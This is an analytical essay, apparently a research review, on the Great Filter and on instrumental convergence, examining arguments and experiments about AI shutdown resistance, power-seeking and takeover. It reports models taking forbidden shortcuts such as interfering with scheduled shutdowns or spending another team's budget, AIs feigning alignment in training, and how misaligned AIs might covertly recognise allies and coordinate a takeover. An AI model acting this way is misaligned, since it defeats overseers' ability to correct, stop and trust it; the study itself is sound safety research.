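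The range of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgement, and another biologist or chemist might choose a much narrower one. The probability of being alone does not depend much on the other factors, though. With all of them set to the most optimistic published values, there is still a 41% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. The reassurance about our future would fail if researchers narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding independent life on Mars could narrow it part of the way, so one can share Bostrom's worry about Mars and still think that the silence alone is no cause for alarm.

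Radio silence is even less surprising than the absence of settlers. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled planets on which life advances or falls back at random, and estimated the chance that a signal would have reached Earth in the roughly 65 years that people have been able to receive one. Over a wide range of assumptions, the median chance was below 42%. It was below 6% if planets typically need about 4.5 billion years, as Earth did, to produce a civilization capable of interstellar communication. But the model covers only signals from a civilization's home planet, so it does not explain why nobody has expanded, which was Hanson's question.

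### Evidence from our own existence

Katja Grace argued in 2010 that the filter probably lies ahead of us. Her argument, which Xu explains in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, relies on the self-indication assumption. Under this assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from everyone who might have existed, and so give more weight to possibilities that contain more people in their position. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if tails. Someone who knows only this, and that they exist, should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

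An early filter might let only one civilization reach our stage, while a late filter might let a million reach it and then stop them all. With the late filter, about a million times as many people would be in our position. Even if we had given it a probability of only one in a thousand beforehand, the assumption would make it about a thousand times as likely as the early one.

This argument supports nearly uniform failure, not just a high risk of it. It gives the most weight to possibilities with as many civilizations at our stage as is consistent with the silence, and that number can be large only if virtually none of them expand. They wouldn't have to die out, because a physical limit on travel could satisfy the argument as well as extinction could. Xu quotes an example from Olson and Ord in which someone is evenly divided between two views about how fast a civilization can expand, a tenth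 or nine-tenths of the speed of light. Under the self-indication assumption, that person should be 99.9% sure of the lower speed, because slower expansion leaves room for about a thousand times as many civilizations at our stage.

The disputed premise is the self-indication assumption. In his best-known objection, Bostrom imagines two equally plausible theories of physics, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells the physicists not to bother with the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the one with more observers is a trillion times more likely. Most people find this absurd, but according to *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, anyone who holds a rival view must accept the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end fairly soon because otherwise we would be unusually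 early among all the people who ever live.

Brewer and colleagues offer a rival method. They multiply the chance that a particular person exists, which rises with the population, by the chance of being that person out of everyone, which falls as the population rises. For example, if the only countries were Wales and the United States, someone born in Wales would have some evidence that the Welsh were a large share of the total population, but no direct evidence about its size. By this method, a late filter would not become more probable just because it meant more people at our stage. It might still become more probable if it made people at our stage a larger share of everyone who ever lives, so giving up the self-indication assumption may not remove every such reason for pessimism.

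Xu, whose post draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, accepts the assumption for the sake of argument but reaches a different conclusion. A civilization that filled a galaxy might run computer simulations containing far more people with experiences like ours than all the planets at our stage could hold. The assumption would then favour possibilities in which civilizations expand, and we would probably be in a simulation. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the assumption to predict a late filter, provided that simulated people could have experiences like ours. Grace's argument is valid if we grant the assumption and leave out simulations, but neither step is a safe basis for a forecast about humanity.

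### Loud and quiet civilizations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimated how often civilizations would have to fail if ours were not the only one in the Galaxy. They call a civilization loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it controls, and quiet if it lacks at least one of these features.

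The model by Hanson and colleagues starts from the puzzle that humanity seems to have arrived early. If intelligent life requires six very unlikely steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 2⁶, or 64, times as likely to produce it. Many stars will far outlast the Sun, so most civilizations should appear long after us. The model assumes that loud civilizations will fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers, which would explain why we appeared so early.

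"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to two billion years. We don't see them because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. They would already have reached most of the places from which they could be seen, and we would never have evolved there.

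If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, the number of quiet ones depends on how often this happens. If each quiet civilization has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming loud, there are 1,000 quiet ones for each loud one. Loud civilizations are extremely far apart in the model, so the chance has to be very low for us to have had any quiet neighbours.

| To expect even one other quiet civilization | The chance of becoming loud must be below about |
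|---|---|
| Ever active anywhere that light could have reached us from | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ever active in our Galaxy | 1 in 10,000 |
| Active in our Galaxy now, if each lasts a million years | 1 in 10 million |

Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of becoming loud should therefore expect only about 0.01 other civilizations in the Galaxy's history. As in the million-civilization example, a 99% risk fits an empty Galaxy much better than a crowded one. We may have had no neighbours, so the table doesn't show that our own chance is below one in 10,000.

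The figures are sensitive to the model's assumptions. They are based on expansion at close to the speed of light, and at half that speed the threshold for our Galaxy would be about one in 1,250. The model also treats humanity's date as typical of when loud civilizations begin. It assumes uniform behaviour too, since all loud civilizations expand at the same speed and last until others displace them, although small differences in speed would probably not change the main result.

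### AI as the filter

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI destroys civilizations before they can settle a second planet. AI improves quickly because it depends mainly on computing, while energy needs, material limits and a harsh environment slow progress in space travel. Garrett expects other civilizations to face the same mismatch and suggests they typically last only 100 to 200 years after they start communicating by radio.

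Garrett's optimistic version of the Drake equation has one new civilization appearing every century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time, which easily explains why radio searches have found none. But about 100 million would have appeared in ten billion years. For an even chance that none of them expanded, each must have had at most about a 7 in a billion chance of expanding.

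An average lifetime of 200 years does not guarantee this. If 999,999 of every million civilizations lasted 100 years and the other lasted 100 million, the average would still be about 200 years. The Galaxy would then have had about 100 long-lived civilizations in its history, each with ample time to cross it. Garrett's mismatch between AI and space travel is a plausible common cause, but it would have to work almost without exception. A civilization with a habitable moon nearby, for example, might settle a second world first.

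The AI could also outlive its makers. Garrett describes two ways a civilization might end. AI-directed weapons could start a nuclear war that destroyed people and machines together, or a superintelligence could eliminate its makers and carry on without them. Garrett accepts that a machine civilization would be well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. Because he sees no sign of one, he infers that something stops machine civilizations as well. This is a further claim about nearly all machine civilizations, and it needs its own explanation.

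One candidate is the assumption in Dougan's depopulation argument that machines stop working once their makers are gone. Ivliev reports Sergey Popov's suggestion that a rational AI would see little point in expanding across the Galaxy. Ivliev replies that spreading out would protect a civilization's knowledge against disaster, and that launching about one probe a year for 10,000 years would send one to every star within 100 light-years. Such probes might be hard to see from a distance, but if an old civilization within reach had sent them, some should probably be in or near the Solar System by now.

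Timing is a further difficulty. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter cannot explain the silence if it acts only after a civilization has launched self-replicating probes, since the probes could continue without the civilization. For AI to be the filter, it would have to become deadly in nearly every civilization before anyone, including the AI itself, could launch such probes.

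AI is a worse candidate for the Great Filter if, as some fear, most powerful AI systems would seek resources whatever their goals. Many of those that destroyed their makers would then expand, and we might see them. We have seen none, which is some evidence that few such systems have arisen within reach of us. It is hardly any evidence about what an AI built on Earth would do, because there may never have been another civilization near us to build one.

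## Instrumental convergence: from most goals to what an AI will do

The idea that powerful AI systems would seek resources, whatever their goals, goes back at least to 2008, when the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published an argument drawn from microeconomics. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains it, any efficient system with a goal would also have certain secondary aims, even if nobody had programmed them in. For example, being switched off would stop a system from making further progress towards almost any goal, so it has a reason to stay on.

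Bostrom restated this in 2012 as the thesis of instrumental convergence. In the version Thorstad quotes, certain things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers often sum these up as power.

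### Three claims in one thesis

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of the thesis tend to run together.

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue it.
- They would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

An agent usually has many goals at once, so it may not pursue something that would be useful for most of them. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about survival, which may help with one of an agent's goals but not with all of them taken together.

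Pursuing something also has drawbacks. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is not going to try, because the money isn't worth the time and the attempt would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligent AI would find few drawbacks in pursuing power. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say what drawbacks an AI would find without assuming something about its desires. This seems right about drawbacks, but the odds of success depend on ability and would rise as AI systems became more capable.

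The last claim is also about how far agents will go to get money or power. Most people want some money, far fewer would rob for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. But a few people have tried, which matters to any argument that needs only some agents to do so.

Even the claim that power is useful requires an account of what it is to promote a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. If power means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. But on that definition, as Gallow says, an AI could gain power without anyone else losing any.

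### What the theorem counts

Turner and colleagues stated the thesis mathematically for their idealized agents. They describe a world as a set of states, each with a reward, and the possible moves between them. Suppose one move opens up a set of futures, and a second move opens up a copy of that set with some states relabelled, and perhaps other futures as well. They prove that, whatever rewards the states have, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the second move as favour the first. Shutdown leaves an agent in a single state for ever, so staying on usually offers more futures.

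For example, suppose an AI can either shut down for good or stay on and then settle permanently in any one of k other end states. It cares only about where it ends up, and each end state has a different reward. It will shut down only if shutdown has the highest reward, which is true of 1/(k + 1) of the ways to assign the rewards to the k + 1 end states. It will stay on under the other k/(k + 1).

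Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and reach any one of three other end states, and the four states are assigned rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 possible assignments. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, and staying on is better in the other 18, or three-quarters. With 99 other end states, staying on is better in 99% of assignments.

These are shares of possible rewards, and they would be probabilities for a real AI only if training were equally likely to produce every possible assignment of rewards. Suppose developers train their AIs to shut down on request, and 95% of training runs succeed. Then we should expect 5% of the resulting AIs to resist shutdown, even though 99% of the possible assignments favour resisting.

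The theorem is also about avoiding shutdown, not taking over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents which care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that resistance to shutdown mainly explains why people could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, not why it would try. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which an AI that wanted to save the whales would also seek.

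The gap would close if disempowering people were the only reliable way for an AI to avoid shutdown. Whether it is depends on how people can shut AIs down, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Dreamland and rearranged values

Thorstad uses an example to show how much the count depends on how someone lists the states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. An AI can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If there are 97 dream states and three other end states, the same calculation gives the result that 97% of the possible assignments favour going to Dreamland.

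If most AIs really would choose the dream states, the danger has an easy solution. But a clever AI might see that the dream states are all much alike and treat them as one. In that case, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support.

A defender could answer that only differences the AI cares about should count. An AI trained to run a factory would probably care about things in the outside world, so it would care which outcome occurs at the factory but not which of 97 ways it uses to count sheep. This is a good answer, but it assumes something about what trained AIs care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

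Thorstad's example of the old lady crossing the street also applies to shutdown. If an AI prefers to be shut down, most rearrangements of its values would make it resist. But if it learned its values from reasonable though imperfect training, it was never likely to end up with one of those rearrangements instead. The comparison assumes that training gives AIs decent values about as reliably as Thorstad's upbringing gave them to him, and people who worry about AI doubt that it does.

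Some defenders of instrumental convergence count plans instead of goals. They say that most plans that would achieve something extremely ambitious would be dangerous to carry out, whatever the agent wanted. That may be true, but an AI would not choose at random from the plans that work. An AI with a strong aversion to lying, for instance, would reject many plans that another AI would accept.

### Goals that training could produce

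*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) answers part of the objection by counting only goals that fit an AI's training. Its example is the video game CoinRun, in which researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training perfectly. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the end.

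In this model, training determines how an AI behaves in the states it has visited, but not how it values other states. Krakovna and Kramar put the AI in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. They take a goal that favours shutdown and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another unfamiliar state. The swap doesn't change the AI's behaviour in training, so the new goal fits the training equally well. If there are n unfamiliar states that the AI can reach and keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead it to avoid shutdown.

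States that an AI can return to have an advantage over shutdown, because shutdown gives its reward only once. Suppose an AI values the reward at each step at 90% of the same reward one step earlier, reaches such a state on its second move and stays there. After discounting, that state's reward counts nine times, compared with once for shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. They assume that the AI learns a goal, that every goal that fits the training is equally likely, and that rewards are never negative. They also assume that the AI cares enough about the future and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

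The result depends mostly on the assumption that all these goals are equally likely, which means that training has no influence on how an AI values unfamiliar states. CoinRun suggests that training does have an influence, since the AI kept doing what had worked before when it reached the new levels, rather than acting randomly. The result also depends on the ban on negative rewards, because an AI that lost a point for every step it took would have a reason to stop. The result improves on a count of all possible goals, but n/(n + 1) is still not the probability that a trained AI will resist shutdown.

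*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could produce AIs that seek power. An AI with misaligned goals would behave as its supervisors wanted for as long as it expected them to penalize anything else. This would earn it high rewards, so training would strengthen the goals behind its good behaviour. If this happened widely, training would be a shared cause of power-seeking, and trained AIs might seek power far more often than any list of possible goals would suggest. But an AI that sincerely wanted what its supervisors wanted would also earn high rewards. Training would make power-seeking nearly universal only if it favoured pretending over sincerity, perhaps because pretending was easier to learn.

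Thorstad expects training to go wrong less badly as it covers more of human life. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it understood the moral objection, but an AI that only pretended to share our values would give the same answer.

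Alarming answers from an AI are also weak evidence of what it will do. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) warned that a language model might express a desire for power only because its training text contained similar passages. It judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong and the evidence from real systems weak at the time. An AI's behavior when it has a real opportunity to gain power is better evidence than its statements about power.

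### Desires drawn at random

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's basic desires are drawn at random, and works out what it would then choose. The imaginary AI, Sia, is equally likely to favour any outcome, and how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes the others. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more acts to choose from, or makes a series of choices, three biases appear.

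- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%, instead of a third each.
- She is often more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose that changing them would make her choose prize A, while keeping them would leave her free to choose A or B. There are three possible results, and she changes her desires only if she likes that result best. If her liking for each is drawn in the same way, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
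- She is more likely to choose acts that give her more choices later. If someone offers her ten prizes, one a day, and she can take only one, there is a 90% chance that she lets the first one go.

The 90% is a substantial bias, but it is a bias towards having more choices, which is different from a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either stop and live or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. If the game has at most ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, depending on how many rounds she is prepared to play. If she is equally likely to adopt any of them, there is a 91% chance that she plays at least once and a 53% chance that she dies.

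It is also unclear what these biases mean for humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but an attempt to remove them would be hard to predict because it would depend on how they fought back. Removing them might free Sia from interference, but it would also remove the choices that other agents create for her. Gallow adds that an outcome can be more likely than some alternative and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom choose either. Gallow concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

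The even odds in a single choice are only weak evidence against the thesis, because agents acquire power to be better placed for later choices. The results about series of choices are a fairer test, and they don't refute all of the thesis. *The Veto Variable* (2026) does not rely on random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting an AI down before it has finished makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. That is a simple and convincing reason for such an AI to count shutdown as a loss, but it doesn't show how much the AI would do to prevent it.

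### When power is worth the risk

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the thesis. Tarsney treats power as the range of outcomes, or of chances of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and more. If the position widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. With some idealization, survival, information and money all fit this description.

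Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first position lets an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, at about 11% each. The second lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first position, because it can rule the disaster out, while an agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because it gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of 11%.

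Near-absolute power, by contrast, would be useful to an agent with almost any goal. Tarsney expects most agents to find it tempting unless their prospects are already very good or they would have to give up too much to get it. In a world of many strong agents, where none can realistically gain such power and trying is dangerous, instrumental convergence may predict very little.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and carrying on as it is at some number in between. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is higher than that number. An AI that values its present situation at 0.6 needs better than a 60% chance, while one that values it at 0.01 will try with a 2% chance. So even if every AI would accept unlimited power as a gift, the share that would fight for it could be anywhere from almost none to almost all.

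An AI might also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think this aversion no more likely than an attraction to power. But developers can try to train AIs to have the aversion, so we do know something about real AIs.

Tarsney does not argue that real AIs will have anything like random goals, or that giving them good ones will be hard. But he says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. So one can think the risk is serious without believing that nearly all AIs would seek power.

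### Whether an AI would protect its goals

Gallow's analysis gives more support to keeping one's goals than to anything else on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons the goal on Monday night, having had no cake to refuse that day, and turns down a slice on Tuesday, when refusing it goes against none of her goals. At no time does she fail to pursue a goal she has.

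Critics reply that the mistake is the earlier decision to let the goal be lost. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that painting the wall is no longer her goal by the time she fails to finish it.

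The critics seem to have the better argument when a goal concerns the state of the world, because whether the wall is blue has nothing to do with what Marian wants on the second day. The objection works better for a goal like Ronya's, if she wanted only to avoid failing at whatever goals she had at the time.

In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and says the paper's target is narrow. An AI could have other reasons to protect its goals. One commenter expects developers to build AIs that judge the future by their present goals, because nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that don't. An AI liable to drop a long task halfway through would be hard to sell. But the commenter's prediction is about the AIs that people are likely to build, so it allows exceptions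 that a law of rationality would rule out.

### Nearly all goals, or only some AIs

In 2014 Bostrom outlined an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence. Gallow notes that Bostrom hedged this carefully, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, predicts outright that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

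Calling catastrophe the "default" can mean that it is almost certain to happen unless something unusual prevents it. That claim holds only if nearly all the goals that training could produce, weighted by how likely each one is, lead to power-seeking on a catastrophic scale.

Exceptions weaken this claim gradually. If only one AI will ever be in a position to take over, and 30% of the goals it might have, weighted in this way, are harmless, then the chance of catastrophe is 70% instead of nearly 100%. Catastrophe is no longer almost certain, but the risk is still very high. The exceptions matter much more if developers can find out what makes them harmless and train the next AI accordingly.

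Carlsmith's argument has a far lower required share. As Thorstad sets it out, it makes six claims about the period up to 2070.

- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act in pursuit of goals.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
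- This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Many misaligned systems may be harmless, such as Thorstad's example of an AI that values people's drinking green tea slightly too highly. Such cases are compatible with the claim that some misaligned systems will seek power. They matter for the next claim, because the systems that do seek power have to overcome everyone who might resist them, possibly including other AIs. Carlsmith's argument therefore allows for a great deal of variety among AIs, provided that the dangerous ones can still prevail.

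### Whether other AIs could stop them

AIs that don't seek power could watch for those that do, repair weaknesses in computer systems and help people respond to an attack. But they may fail to notice the danger or have no interest in preventing it, and they can do little unless people give them access and authority. People who do so are relying on these AIs to be as harmless as they seem.

The number of harmless AIs matters less than the kind of attack a dangerous one could carry out. If an AI needed years to gain control of factories and power stations, others would have many opportunities to notice and interfere. If it could design a virus that killed most people within weeks, 99 well-meaning AIs might find out too late. An AI far more capable than the rest could also defeat a large majority. Harmless AIs are therefore most useful as a check if they are about as capable as the dangerous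 ones and attacks are slow enough to stop.

Strong defences may also stop some AIs from trying. The AI that valued its present situation at 0.6 would attempt a takeover if it had an 80% chance of success, but not if other AIs had reduced its chance to 40%. It would then behave like an AI with no interest in power. This is a benefit of having many capable AIs with different goals, but it lasts only while the chance of success stays low. A 40% chance would not deter an AI that valued its present situation at 0.01.

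### Whether a takeover would need many AIs

Suppose 100 equally capable AIs are in use, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to join a takeover. The danger depends on how many of them a takeover requires and whether their dispositions are independent.

| Willing AIs needed for a takeover | Chance of having enough if the 100 are independent | Chance if all 100 are alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.997% | 10% |
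| 15 | 7% | 10% |
| 30 | About 1 in 40 million | 10% |

Variety among AIs raises the risk of a takeover if one AI is enough to carry it out, and greatly lowers the risk if 30 are needed. When all 100 are alike, for instance because they are copies of one model, the chance is 10% in every row. For AIs from different developers who use similar training methods, the chance would fall somewhere between the two columns.

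Even if enough AIs were willing, they would have to find one another before they could work together. If an AI sounded out others at random, and every unwilling one reported it, the chance that the first five were all willing would be one in 100,000 in the independent case. But they might find safer ways to recognize allies, such as signals that people and other AIs don't notice.

The AIs would also have to agree on what to do with the power they gained. Tarsney points out that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If everyone in a group is happy to let anyone else choose the pizza, each of them has complete power over the toppings. But AIs with different goals would probably want different futures, and each would have reason to fear that the others would turn on it after the takeover. Some might prefer a secure place in a world run by people. Still, people who disagree about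 almost everything do form alliances, and AIs might be better than people at making promises that others could check.

Copies of one model could cooperate more easily, since each could predict fairly well what the others would do. If they all wanted the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, none of them would care which copy was in charge. But if each copy wanted to keep itself running, they would compete for the same computers, despite their identical training.

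## How much AI systems differ in tested behaviour

Researchers can measure how often existing AI models resist shutdown or take resources without permission, and compare the rates across models. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models from seven developers routine jobs on a simulated workplace computer. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut that could help finish it. Many of the shortcuts were small-scale versions of behaviour that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, such as interfering with a scheduled shutdown or spending another team's budget.

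There were seven jobs, each in eight versions, and every model did every version three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

### Differences between models

Two of Google's Gemini models took the shortcut in 57 of 336 runs (17%), while the other eight models took it in 29 of 1,344 (2.2%). The two Gemini models accounted for 20% of the runs but 66.3% of the shortcuts. The gap between the two rates was 14.8 percentage points, and it nearly always stayed between 3 and 29 points when the researchers repeatedly redrew the jobs and models at random from those tested. These ten models clearly differ, but two models are too few to show that all of Google's models behave this way.

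Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut in 168 runs each. By the rule of three, each model's true rate could still be as high as 1.8% in further runs of the same seven jobs. Because the runs covered only seven jobs, either model might take shortcuts in up to 35% of new kinds of job.

Whether AI models "tend to" take such shortcuts depends on whether one counts models or runs. Eight of the ten models did so at least once, but 95% of all runs contained no shortcut. These figures don't support an argument that needs nearly every AI to behave this way on nearly every occasion. They give much more support to an argument that needs it to happen only once, since at 2.2% per run, 100 independent runs have an 89% chance of including at least one case. But misspending a budget is much less serious than a takeover, and the rate for more serious acts could be very different.

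### Differences between situations

Each job had eight versions, which differed in the rules, the stakes and whether the approved procedure worked. These totals cover all ten models and are calculated from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the approved procedure works | 4 |
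| Same, but someone is watching | 6 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Same, but the stakes are critical and existential | 3 |
| Same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it is no use | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the approved procedure is blocked | 37 |

Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical made no difference. The models also largely ignored a permitted shortcut that didn't help them, which fits the idea that agents pursue certain means because those means are useful. But even when only the shortcut would finish the job, the models did not take it in 173 of 210 runs. In one of those runs, GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the job unfinished.

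In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, studied how situations affect AI behaviour on a much larger scale. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings, and varied 12 features of each setting independently. Six features, such as a threat to replace the AI, were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. The others included the date and instructions about how independently to act.

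The strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the models' unauthorized behaviour. Some of the largest effects came from giving a model a goal, setting that goal against what people wanted, and telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of. Whether an unauthorized act would work had little effect, which is some evidence that the models were not choosing it for its results.

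That seems to conflict with the finding that models ignored useless shortcuts. A likely explanation is that Järviniemi and colleagues, as they acknowledge, signalled this feature more subtly than the others, so the models may have missed it. In the workplace jobs, a model could often see that the approved procedure had failed. A closer review confirmed that 83 of the 86 shortcuts were attempts to complete the job, and in 74 of those the model had tried the approved procedure first.

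### Differences within one model

The same model can behave very differently at different stages of its training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested successive versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B on 76 written scenarios about topics such as shutdown and deception. Another AI judged whether each answer showed the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

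The rate was 25% after the model had learned from example answers. It peaked at 46% early in a later training stage, which rewarded answers a computer could check, such as solutions to maths problems, and had fallen to 12% by the end of that stage.

These figures are rough. With 76 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 58% for the peak and from 5% to 20% for the final version. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak, so Alparslan and colleagues advise caution about the exact rates. The overall fall is better supported. Between the 25% result and the 12% result, the behaviour disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in only three. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 36% to 22%.

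A stage of training that rewarded correct answers changed the rate almost fourfold, which nobody could have predicted by counting the goals an AI might have.

Instructions can change the rate even more, without retraining. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave six versions of the Qwen3 model the same scenarios, with a short added text that either encouraged or forbade such behaviour. The rate for one version was 82% with the encouraging text and 3% with the forbidding text.

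Versions not trained to follow instructions changed by only 35 to 42 points, so this training may make a model easier to push in either direction. A developer could use a few lines of text to make nearly every copy of a model behave well, but a malicious user could use a few different lines to make one copy behave badly.

Reminders also affected the two Gemini models unequally. In three of the workplace jobs where the approved procedure was blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in seven of nine runs without a reminder to report such problems, and in none of nine with one. Gemini 3 Flash took it in six runs without the reminder and four with it.

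### Similar answers from different models

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

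An attractive wrong answer might mislead people in the same way as AI systems, so it helps to compare the two. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for effective sample size, any number of forecasters with errors as correlated as those models' would be equivalent to at most 1.3 independent forecasters. The limit for the human forecasters would be between three and ten.

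Consulting more models can help less than their number suggests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates that 17 models that interpret images were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

Claims about all agents depend most on how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), compared with about 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Some problems may be hard for any model, but the result shows that pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole population of models fails together.

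Models also resemble one another when no answer is right or wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and scored how close the answers were in meaning, where 1 means the same. One model's repeated answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

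Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that two answers to the same request score about 0.7 for similarity even if they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They also point out that Jiang and colleagues did not test people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity. But pairs of answers in that study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The similarity is therefore smaller than it first looked, but some remains.

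Models that write alike may still act differently. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models ranked types of question similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. They agreed less on tasks from different industries, where the correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6 and a few pairs hardly agreed at all. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, and found that the Claude models always settled on a final version while GPT-4o almost never did.

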